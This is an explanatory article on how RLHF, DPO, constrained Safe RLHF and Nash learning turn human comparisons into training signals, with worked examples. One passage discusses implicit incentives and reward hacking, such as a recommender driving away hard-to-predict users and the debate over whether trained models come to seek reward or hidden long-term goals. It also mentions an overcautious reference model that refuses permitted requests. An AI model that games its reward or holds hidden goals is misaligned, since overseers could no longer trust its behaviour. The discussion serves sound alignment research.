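# How preference-based optimisation differs from reward and cost minimisation in RLHF-trained language models

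## What are the three kinds of training signal, and what does "incentive" mean here?

Broadly, developers build a chat assistant by training a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then adjusting it using people's judgements of its answers. There are three main ways to turn those judgements into a training signal. Developers can fit the model directly to records of which answer people preferred. They can train a second network to score answers, and push the model towards high scores. They can also train two scoring networks, one for usefulness and one for harm, and push the model towards usefulness while keeping harm under a limit. All three methods start from much the same kind of data, but whether they push a model towards the same behaviour depends on an assumption about how people compare answers, and on a penalty that keeps the model close to where it started.

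### The model as a policy

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, use the example "The color of the sky". The model picks "is", adds it to the text, picks "blue", and continues until it picks a token that marks the end. The probability of the whole response is the product of its token probabilities. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns from scores on its own actions, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each situation. A language model is a policy in which the prompt $x$ is the situation, the response $y$ is the action, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the response given the prompt.

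No rule determines whether a paragraph is helpful in the way that the rules of Go determine who won, so developers have to learn the reward from data. Training a model to predict text does not provide this reward either. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people share. A good model of human text should represent the misconception, but developers would not want an assistant to assert it in half of its answers on the subject.

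### From comparisons to a trained model

The method that filled the gap began outside language. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of an agent playing Atari games or moving a simulated robot, and picked the better clip. A network learned a score that predicted their choices, and the agent trained on that score. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) applied the method to text. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) used it to train summarisers of Reddit posts, and *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to general requests, producing InstructGPT. Labellers preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter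 InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times larger.

People are asked for comparisons rather than marks out of ten because, when Ziegler and colleagues tried asking for absolute scores, people struggled to make fine distinctions consistently. In their tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful for training as absolute scores.

InstructGPT's training had three steps, and they remain the classic form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

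The first is supervised tuning. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the developers trained GPT-3 to imitate such answers on some 13,000 prompts. All later training starts from this tuned model. The developers also keep a frozen copy as the reference model, written $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, to measure how far later training moves the model from it.

Next comes the reward model. For each of about 33,000 prompts, labellers ranked between four and nine responses. A ranking of nine responses breaks down into 36 preference pairs, each consisting of two responses to one prompt and a label for the winner. The developers took the supervised model, removed its final layer, and trained what was left to output a single number $r(x,y)$ for a prompt and a response. The link between numbers and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which takes the chance of preferring one response to another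 to be a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A one-point lead corresponds to winning about 73% of comparisons. The judgements behind these scores are noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on their choices predicted the same labellers' choices about 72% of the time.

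The last step is reinforcement learning proper. The policy writes responses to fresh prompts (about 31,000 of them for InstructGPT, with no human labels attached), the reward model scores each one, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, shifts probability towards responses that scored well. From each score the developers subtract a charge for drifting away from the reference model. On average this charge is proportional to the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

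$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model match exactly, and it grows as the policy puts more probability on responses that are rare under the reference model. If a policy always gives one particular response, and the reference model gives that response half the time, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. If the reference model gives it one time in a thousand, the divergence is about 6.9. A number β sets the penalty per unit of divergence, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference model.

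Since 2022, RLHF has relied less strictly on human feedback. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that most popular preference datasets now use a strong language model's judgments. For the open model Olmo 3, released in 2025, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model of the same family. Training uses a preference pair in the same way regardless of who or what picked the preferred response.

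### Three objectives

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, drops the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. It gives every response an implicit reward, which is β times the log of how much more, or less, probable the response has become since the reference model:

$$\hat{r}(x,y) = \beta \log\big(\pi(y \mid x) \,/\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

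Write $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one. Training minimises the average, over the dataset, of

$$-\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}(x,y_w) - \hat{r}(x,y_l)\big)$$

The difference in the bracket is the margin, and the loss falls as the margin grows. Training therefore aims to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measured from their starting values. The loss uses the Bradley-Terry formula with the implicit reward in place of $r$. Standard DPO is offline training, since the policy learns from a fixed set of pairs without generating its own responses. Lambert lists Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

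RLHF in the classic form maximises the average learned reward, minus the charge for drift:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over prompts and over responses that the policy itself produces, which makes this online training.

The constrained objective answers a difficulty that both of these share. When a user asks for something dangerous, a single verdict on "the better response" has to fold usefulness and harm together, and it is not clear in what proportion. Ouyang and colleagues ran into exactly this. They put helpfulness first in training, and then asked labellers to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, since that was what they really cared about. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, split the question. Their crowdworkers ranked each pair of responses once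 for helpfulness and once, independently, for harmlessness, and also marked every response as safe or unsafe against 14 categories of harm. The helpfulness rankings train a reward model. The harmlessness rankings and the safety marks train a cost model $c(x,y)$, which gives positive numbers to unsafe responses and negative numbers to safe ones, with zero as the border. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) gives the resulting objective in a form that lines up with the classic one:

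$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[c(x,y)\big] \le \tau$$

The policy should be as useful as possible without straying too far from the reference model, while keeping its average cost at or below the limit τ. In practice, a Lagrange multiplier λ enforces the limit. It is a weight on cost that rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays within it.

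Seeking reward differs from avoiding cost only when the cost has a limit. Without one, minimising $c$ is the same problem as maximising $-c$, and subtracting a fixed multiple of cost from the reward gives $r - \lambda c$, which is one more score to maximise. Every further point on such an open-ended score counts, so a large enough gain in usefulness can offset any amount of harm. With a threshold τ, no gain in usefulness makes up for an average cost above τ, and once the average is under τ there is nothing to gain from lowering it further. A threshold also needs a scale with a meaningful zero. Comparisons fix only the differences between scores, which is why the separate safe and unsafe marks matter so much to the cost model.

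### What an incentive is

"Incentive" has a narrower meaning in machine learning than in descriptions of people, where it suggests a motive. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) uses the word to mean that a learner can improve its performance on whatever its developers measure by behaving in some way. The paper's example is a news recommender graded on how well it predicts clicks. The recommender could raise its grade by becoming better at prediction, which is all its developers had in mind, or by driving away the readers who are hard to predict.

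An implicit incentive is a behaviour that an objective favours although nobody asked for it. In a clear early example from work on language models, Ziegler and colleagues told their labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not tell them to penalise copying. The trained models became "smart copiers" that mostly lifted whole sentences from the source. Copying is an easy way to be accurate, and the researchers suspected that some labellers also used it as a quick check for accuracy.

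Training does not always produce the behaviour that an incentive favours. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if the behaviour would raise the score, revealed if the learner would pick the behaviour up more often than chance given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the learner actually does so. To distinguish these cases, they built a small prediction task in which one wrong forecast made later targets easier to predict. Learners trained by plain gradient descent did not learn to make that forecast. When the researchers added an outer loop that periodically replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best, learners in many runs began making it, though the loss function was the same.

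The sentence "this objective favours flattery" could mean several things. It could be a claim about the optimum, the policy that would score best with unlimited data and perfect optimisation. This is a mathematical question, and two objectives that look quite different can have the same optimum.

It could instead be about the path training takes with a finite set of noisy labels and a finite number of steps. The optimum only partly predicts that path. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model.

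"Incentive" could also refer to the goals that a model ends up with, if it has any, though this is the most contested reading. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that in policy-gradient methods, the family that includes PPO, reward strengthens whatever computation led to it, and that this need not produce a system that aims at reward. He points out that evolution selected for genetic fitness but did not produce creatures that optimise for it. The writer Gwern, in a reply recorded in the forum discussion *when is reward ever the optimization target*, argues that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, explain that the dispute is hard to settle from training behaviour because a model that seeks reward, a model with a patchwork of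 context-bound habits and a model with some nearly arbitrary long-term goal could all score highly. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a more modest version of the same problem, in which two agents reach identical accuracy, one by searching for evidence and the other by guessing from memory, but only the agent that searches can handle facts it has not memorised.

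Claims about implicit incentives describe which outputs training makes more likely, both at the optimum and on the path to it. Whether the resulting model wants anything is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

### One prompt, three responses

An invented example makes the objectives easier to compare. A user asks how to clear a badly blocked drain as fast as possible, and the model has only three possible responses. Response A politely declines to help. Response B explains how to use a plunger and a drain snake, and when to call a plumber. Response C gives confident, well-organised steps for mixing household cleaners and promises an instant result, but doesn't mention that the mixture gives off toxic gas.

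| Response | Reference probability | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0.5 | 0 | −1 |
| B: useful and safe | 0.4 | 1 | −1 |
| C: looks most useful, harmful | 0.1 | 2 | +3 |

The reference model is overcautious. It refuses half the time and seldom gives the dangerous answer. The rewards come from raters who judged only usefulness and, like many readers, mistook C's confidence for quality. The costs come from raters who looked for danger and scored A and B equally far on the safe side of zero and C well on the unsafe side.

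Dai and colleagues illustrate the same tension with a request for advice on becoming a serial killer, where a refusal is more harmless but a full answer is more helpful. Their example has only these two responses, and neither is both helpful and harmless. Here B is both, and most people would want the model to give it. But C ranks first in the reward column, and B has the same value as a refusal in the cost column.

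## What does the Bradley-Terry model read from a comparison, and what does it leave out?

The Bradley-Terry model is much older than language models. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published it in 1952, Ernst Zermelo had studied the same idea in the 1920s, and the Elo ratings of chess players rest on an equivalent formula. With the drain example's usefulness scores of 0 for the refusal A, 1 for the safe answer B and 2 for the dangerous answer C, it gives these predictions:

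| Comparison | Gap in score | Share preferring the first | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| B over A | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| C over B | 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| C over A | 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |

Training a reward model runs this in the other direction. Developers start from the choices and look for the scores that make those choices most probable. For a single pair, that means minimising the logistic loss

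$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose raters compare A and B repeatedly and choose B about 73% of the time. A reward model that scores the two equally has an average loss of 0.693. Scoring B one point higher lowers the loss to 0.582, but scoring it two points higher raises it again, to 0.665, because the loss on the 27% of comparisons where raters chose A grows faster than the loss on the rest shrinks. The loss is lowest when the predicted rate matches the observed one. If raters always chose B, widening the gap between the scores would always reduce the loss, which causes trouble for direct preference training on hard labels.

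### What the scale measures

Rearranging the formula shows what a gap in score means:

$$r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2) = \log \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)}$$

The right-hand side is the log-odds of the preference, so each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The scale therefore reflects how consistently raters agree, which can be very different from how much better a response is. If two answers are identical except for a glaring typo in one, and 99 raters in 100 choose the clean one, it leads by 4.6 points. If one piece of medical advice would lead to a far better outcome than another, but most readers can't tell, raters might split 60 to 40 in its favour. It would then lead by 0.4 points, less than a tenth of the lead produced by the typo.

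Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give one set of assumptions that produces the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has a single true value. Each annotator perceives that value plus a personal error, and picks whichever response looks better. If the differences between annotators' errors follow a logistic distribution, the result is the Bradley-Terry model. A normal distribution gives a slightly different curve, known as the Thurstone model. Reward is then measured in units of rater error, so if more careful raters made errors half as large, every gap in reward would double even though the responses were the same.

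Sun and colleagues don't think this matters much. They argue that a reward model is for picking out good responses, so it only has to rank them correctly, a property they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward gives the same winner. They therefore drop the Bradley-Terry structure and train an ordinary classifier to predict, from each response separately, whether it won or lost its comparison. The classifier's log-odds then serve as the reward. They tested this approach in more than 12,000 runs, with six base models, two datasets and six levels of label noise, and report that it works as an alternative.

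This defence holds if a developer samples several responses and keeps the one with the highest score. It is weaker when training maximises an average under a constraint. For example, one policy always gives B, and another tosses a coin between A and C. If A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2, both policies average 1. If C scores 10 instead, the coin toss averages 5 and does better, and if C scores 1.1, it averages 0.55 and does worse. The ranking of the responses is the same in all three cases. An unconstrained policy would always give C under any of these scores, but the KL penalty constrains the policy, so the spacing between scores affects how far it moves.

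### No zero point

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for a prompt doesn't change its predictions. Scores of 100, 101 and 102 for A, B and C fit the raters' choices exactly as well as 0, 1 and 2. More generally, $r(x,y)$ can be replaced with $r(x,y) + f(x)$ for any function $f$ of the prompt, because $f(x)$ cancels out of every comparison. More data doesn't remove this ambiguity, since Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons, a Bradley-Terry reward model converges to the true reward only up to an additive constant.

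A comparison therefore records which response is better, but not whether either is good enough. If all three answers about the drain were dangerous, but raters still preferred one to another at the same rates as before, the reward model would learn the same scores.

Other signals do have a fixed zero. A program passes or fails its tests, and an arithmetic answer is right or wrong, whatever the alternatives were. The "safe" and "unsafe" labels that set a cost model's zero don't depend on the alternatives either. Absolute ratings also have fixed points if raters understand the scale in the same way. On a helpfulness scale from 0 to 4, for example, a 0 means the response didn't help.

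Ratings went out of favour because people struggled to give them consistently, but few researchers had compared them with preferences on equal terms. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, collected both from the same annotators on the same responses. Each annotator rated two responses separately, then chose between them and said whether the winner was slightly better, better or much better. Annotators could also mark that neither response was valid. The researchers left those labels out of the training data, so the reward model was not trained on the only comparison label that recorded absolute failure.

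Preferences and helpfulness ratings largely agreed, with a correlation of 0.90 between the strength of a preference and the difference in ratings. But when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so comparisons can capture small differences that a five-point scale misses.

Wang and colleagues then trained reward models on each kind of data, starting from the same 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested the reward models on RewardBench, which measures how often a model gives the better of two responses the higher score.

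| Training data | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Comparisons, winner only | 91.5 |
| Comparisons, weighted by strength of preference | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then weighted comparisons | 93.7 |

Finally, pushing the last model's weights further in the direction that training had moved them raised its score to 94.1. The differences are small and come from one dataset of about 7,000 pairs, but comparisons did worst when training used only the winner, and nearly matched ratings when it also used the strength of the preference. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether training uses everything the annotators provided.

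RewardBench tests only the ordering of pairs, so it doesn't measure how useful a fixed scale is. A model trained on ratings gives scores that mostly stay between 0 and 4, so a developer can discard every training example that scores below 3. The best Bradley-Terry model in the study gave scores from −33.5 to 2.7 on the benchmark's responses. A score of −5 from such a model means little without its scores for other responses to the same prompt.

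### Many raters, one score

The assumptions behind the formula treat annotators as imperfect judges of one true value, but they may also want different things. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example with three people and three responses:

| Rater | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $y_3$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ |
| 2 | $y_2$ | $y_3$ | $y_1$ |
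| 3 | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | $y_3$ |

Each person's preferences are consistent, but in the pooled data two thirds prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$, two thirds prefer $y_2$ to $y_3$, and two thirds prefer $y_3$ to $y_1$. No set of scores can reproduce this cycle. If the dataset covers the three pairs equally, the best fit gives all the responses the same score and predicts an even split for every pair. If the developers never compare $y_1$ with $y_3$, the best fit gives $y_1$ the highest score and predicts that 80% of people prefer it to $y_3$, when in fact 67% prefer $y_3$. The winner therefore depends on which pairs the developers compare, and Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence arises whenever the Bradley-Terry model can't represent the pooled preferences exactly.

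Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, work out what the scores represent in such cases. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that influences a judgement but isn't part of the reward model's input, such as who the rater was. They prove that, with unlimited data and all pairs sampled equally often, the learned reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to the average rate at which people prefer a response to the alternatives. This rate doesn't directly account for how much the outcome of a comparison matters to anyone.

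Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Training on these users' preferences makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which slightly helps most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

Suppose the safe answer B in the drain example has two versions. The longer one adds a paragraph warning people who have already poured a chemical cleaner down the drain that plunging could splash it into their eyes. Four in five users haven't poured in a cleaner and find the extra paragraph slightly annoying.

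| Users | Share | Value of short version | Value of version with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaner in the drain | 80% | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Cleaner in the drain | 20% | 0 | 0.8 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.72 |

The warning makes the answer better on average. But if all users choose the version they value more, 80% choose the short version without the warning, and a Bradley-Terry model gives it a lead of 1.4 points. The labels would be the same if the minority had only a trivial reason for wanting the warning.

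Ratings would give the right result in this case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted to ratings by least squares converges to the average value, which here favours the warning. This assumes that people report their values honestly and use the scale in the same way. An average also gives the most influence to people with the most extreme views, which the researchers say could be dangerous. They also prove that no method can always recover even the ranking of average values from comparisons alone, however much data it has. Ordinary preference learning does recover that ranking if disagreement is equally large for every response and has a fairly regular shape. The warning example does not meet the first condition, because users disagree far more about the short version than about the long one.

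Hidden context can also come from the question that raters answer. Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, a widely used public collection, combines comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on each half and one on the whole, then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one 52% of the time, the harmlessness model 4%, and the combined model 25%. But the harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging which response was more helpful. The researchers also trained a model to predict a range of possible scores for each response and judged responses by the low end of that range. This reduced the rate for the combined data from 25% to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. They didn't train chatbots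 with any of these reward models.

### How much pooling can cost

People sometimes choose the response they value less, which the calculation with the two versions of B ignored. They make fewer of these mistakes when they have a lot at stake, so the mistakes carry information. If each user follows a personal Bradley-Terry model, they prefer $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability $\sigma(k(u_1 - u_2))$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the two responses to that user and $k$ is how reliably choices follow values. With $k = 10$, the majority chooses the short version 73% of the time and the minority almost never does, so the short version wins 58% of comparisons overall. With $k = 1$, the majority chooses it only 52% of the time and the minority 31%. The short version then wins 48% overall, so the noisier choices favour the version with the warning, which is the better result.

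Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, use this set-up to ask how bad pooling can get. They define the distortion of a training method as the best achievable average value divided by the average value that the method achieves, in the worst case over all possible populations. A distortion of 1 is perfect. In the drain example with $k = 10$, choosing the short version gives a ratio of 0.72 to 0.64, or 1.125, but other populations are much worse. If each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

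$$\frac{k}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-k}}{1 - e^{-k}}$$

This is about 1.08 for $k = 1$ and 5 for $k = 10$. The proof constructs a population in which a small minority cares intensely about one response and no others, while the majority very slightly prefers all the others. With the right group sizes, the population splits evenly on every pair of responses. No amount of comparison data can then reveal which response the minority needs.

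RLHF does worse than this limit. Without a KL constraint, its distortion is at least about $k$ for large $k$, and at most on the order of $k^2$. With a KL constraint, it can grow exponentially in $k$. DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis, so it has the same problem.

The exponential case depends on a mismatch between the comparisons and the reference model. Suppose there are three responses, $a$, $b$ and $c$, and nearly all the comparisons in the dataset involve $c$. Most people love $c$, like $a$ a little and get nothing from $b$, but a tiny minority wants only $b$. Both $a$ and $b$ usually lose to $c$. If the minority is just large enough, $b$ loses slightly less often, so it gets a higher reward than $a$ even though $a$ is far better on average. This does no damage while the policy can move to $c$. But if the reference model hardly ever produces $c$, the constraint limits the policy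 to $a$ and $b$, and training favours $b$. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether anything this bad can happen when the compared responses come from the reference model itself. This matters because developers often sample comparisons from a model close to the one they are training. All of these figures are worst cases and don't show how much value a typical chatbot loses.

### Optimising the win rate instead

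An alternative is to give up on scoring responses individually. In Nash learning from human feedback, the method that Munos and colleagues propose, a network takes two responses together and predicts how often a randomly chosen person would prefer the first. Such a preference model can represent cycles. With ideal data its predictions also don't depend on which pairs the developers sampled, as they would for a reward model. Training then looks for a policy that no other policy beats:

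$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} \; P(\pi \succ \pi')$$

Here $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the chance that a person prefers a response from $\pi$ to one from $\pi'$. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, where neither side of a contest can gain by changing its strategy. For the three raters with cyclic preferences, the equilibrium gives each response a third of the time. In practice the objective also includes a KL penalty on both sides, which guarantees a single equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies this equilibrium with the quantal response equilibrium, a concept economists use for players who favour better moves without always choosing the best one.

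Win-rate optimisation creates a different incentive from reward maximisation, because a win counts the same however decisive it is. If a response's win rate against a rival rises from 90% to 99%, it gains only 0.09 in win rate, but its lead in Bradley-Terry reward grows from 2.2 points to 4.6. Reward maximisation can therefore favour a policy that is occasionally far better than its rivals but often poor, while win-rate optimisation favours one that does well against every competitor.

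Maximising average reward and maximising the chance of being preferred can favour different policies, even if the Bradley-Terry model describes people perfectly. Munos and colleagues give an example with scores of 0, 2.2 and 0.69 for three responses, and a constraint that the policy must give the first exactly twice as often as the second. A policy that uses only the first two has an average reward of 0.73, against 0.69 for always giving the third, but people prefer the third response to the mixed policy's responses 50.5% of the time. Without the constraint, both objectives would favour giving the second response every time.

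Neither objective corrects the raters' judgement. On the original drain prompt, C beats A 88% of the time and B 73% of the time, so without a KL penalty Nash learning chooses the dangerous answer, just as reward maximisation does. It also drops the warning when $k = 10$, because 58% of comparisons favour the short version. Nash learning does offer a better guarantee. Gölz and colleagues prove that its distortion never exceeds the lower bound that applies to every method, with or without a KL constraint. At equilibrium, no permitted policy, including the one with the highest average value, beats the Nash policy on average. The proof uses this to limit how far the Nash policy's average value can fall below the highest.

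Evidence from actual training is more limited. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise Reddit posts and used the language model PaLM 2 as the judge. PaLM 2 preferred the best of their Nash-trained models to an RLHF baseline about 60% of the time. A version trained only to beat the fixed starting model lost to the same baseline in 85% of comparisons. The researchers warn against treating this as a fair comparison of the methods, because one relied on a preference model and the other on a reward model, and those models may have differed in quality.

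The guarantee also covers only the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, point out that a particular group of users can still do much worse, and that a chatbot with user accounts needn't treat everyone alike. If an assistant knew who had already poured cleaner down the drain, it could show the warning only to them, which would raise average value to 0.8, higher than any single answer can achieve. Their algorithm learns one policy that depends on which groups a user belongs to, and it keeps distortion within the same limit for every group at once, even if the groups overlap. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, training on one simulated comparison per person. Distortion for the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. Developers must name the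 groups in advance and know who belongs to them. Brodkey and colleagues also show that if membership is unrelated to what people want, the original limit still applies and no algorithm can improve on it.

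## When do preference optimisation and reward maximisation lead to the same model?

RLHF and DPO lead to the same policy under ideal conditions, although the procedures look quite different. Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss by rearranging the RLHF objective.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt, so that $x$ can drop out of the notation. With the KL penalty written out, RLHF maximises

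$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

The reward $r$ is the same as $\beta \log \exp(r/\beta)$, so it can move inside the logarithm. The bracket then becomes

$$-\beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

The denominator is nearly a policy itself, except that its values for the different responses don't add up to 1. Dividing by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, fixes that:

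$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

In terms of $\pi^*$, the whole objective is

$$\beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

The policy affects only the second term. A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions match, so $\pi^*$ is the one best policy. It multiplies each reference probability by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and rescales the results. For the drain example with β = 1:

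| Response | Reference probability | exp(reward) | Product | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: refusal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 | 21.5% |
| B: useful and safe | 0.4 | 2.72 | 1.09 | 46.7% |
| C: looks most useful, harmful | 0.1 | 7.39 | 0.74 | 31.8% |

A policy that always gave C would get the highest reward, 2, but its divergence from the reference model would be 2.30, for a total of −0.30. The reference model gets an average reward of 0.60 with no penalty. The best policy gets an average reward of 1.10 with a penalty of 0.26, for a total of 0.84.

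### From the policy back to the reward

The formula also works in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The first term is the implicit reward. In the example it is −0.84 for A, 0.16 for B and 1.16 for C. Adding log Z (0.84) to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

For a real model nobody can compute $Z$ exactly, because the sum runs over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ responses of 100 tokens alone. But $Z$ is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels out of the difference in the Bradley-Terry formula:

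$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\big(\hat{r}^*(y_1) - \hat{r}^*(y_2)\big)$$

Here $\hat{r}^*$ is the implicit reward of the best policy, so the formula expresses people's choices through that policy, without any separate reward. DPO puts the policy in training, $\pi_\theta$, in place of $\pi^*$ and looks for the policy that makes the recorded choices most probable. That means minimising

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\hat{r}_\theta(y_w) - \hat{r}_\theta(y_l)\big)\big]$$

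Here $\hat{r}_\theta(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi_\theta(y)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big)$ takes the place of a reward model's score. Lambert remarks in his textbook chapter *Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO seems to train a policy directly but at its core learns a reward model, and that people often miss this.

Rewards written this way can represent any preferences that the Bradley-Terry model can express. The constant that comparisons leave undetermined doesn't affect the best policy, because adding it to every score multiplies every product in the table by the same factor. Rafailov and colleagues prove that in each family of rewards that differ only by such constants, exactly one can serve as an implicit reward, the one for which $Z$ equals 1. Families of rewards and policies therefore correspond one to one.

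### The conditions for a shared solution

Suppose a share $p$ of raters prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and the labels show that share accurately. If $m$ is the difference between the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$, DPO's average loss on this pair is

$$-p \log \sigma(m) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(m) = p$, so $m$ settles at the true difference in reward, which is 1 for B against A. At that point, each label in favour of B pushes the policy towards B with weight 0.27, and each label in favour of A pushes it back with weight 0.73. The pushes balance because 73% of the labels favour B and 27% favour A.

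Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, state the result in terms of odds, and it holds for perfectly optimised RLHF as well as for perfectly optimised DPO:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In the drain example with β = 1, B should be 0.8 × 2.72 = 2.17 times as probable as A, and C should be 0.2 × 7.39 = 1.48 times as probable as A. The only probabilities that have these ratios and add up to 1 are 21.5% for A, 46.7% for B and 31.8% for C, which are the RLHF policy's probabilities.

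The argument relies on several assumptions:

- The labels show how often people prefer each response, and not just which response won once.
- The comparisons cover every response and link them all, directly or through other responses. If no pair included C, the loss would fix the ratio of B to A but leave C's share open.
- The policy can represent $\pi^*$, and the reward model can represent the true reward. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) credits earlier work with showing that RLHF and DPO perform equally well when the available policies and the available rewards match one to one.
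- Both methods use the same reference model and the same β.
- Training finds the exact optimum.

The last assumption fails even in simple settings. Rafailov and colleagues trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the known true reward. Across 22 runs of several methods, DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of divergence from the reference model, even when PPO trained on the classifier's scores. In theory, no policy can earn a higher reward than the exact RLHF solution at the same divergence, so PPO must have failed to reach that solution.

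The two methods can lead to the same model even when people's preferences don't follow the Bradley-Terry model. Both fit scores to the same pairs with the same logistic loss, and each family of scores corresponds to one policy. If people's preferences run in a cycle, for example, reward modelling and DPO still arrive at the same best-fitting scores, and so at the same policy. But those scores describe people's preferences accurately only if the Bradley-Terry assumption holds.

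Not every method that trains directly on preferences has the same solution as RLHF. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), a survey, describes a general objective by Azar and colleagues. It applies an increasing function to the probability that a response beats a comparison response, averages the result, and subtracts a KL penalty. If the function is the log-odds and the Bradley-Terry model holds, the best policy is the same as DPO's, because the log-odds are then differences in reward. If the function leaves the probability unchanged, the objective is the average win rate minus the KL penalty, which gives a different method called identity preference optimisation (IPO).

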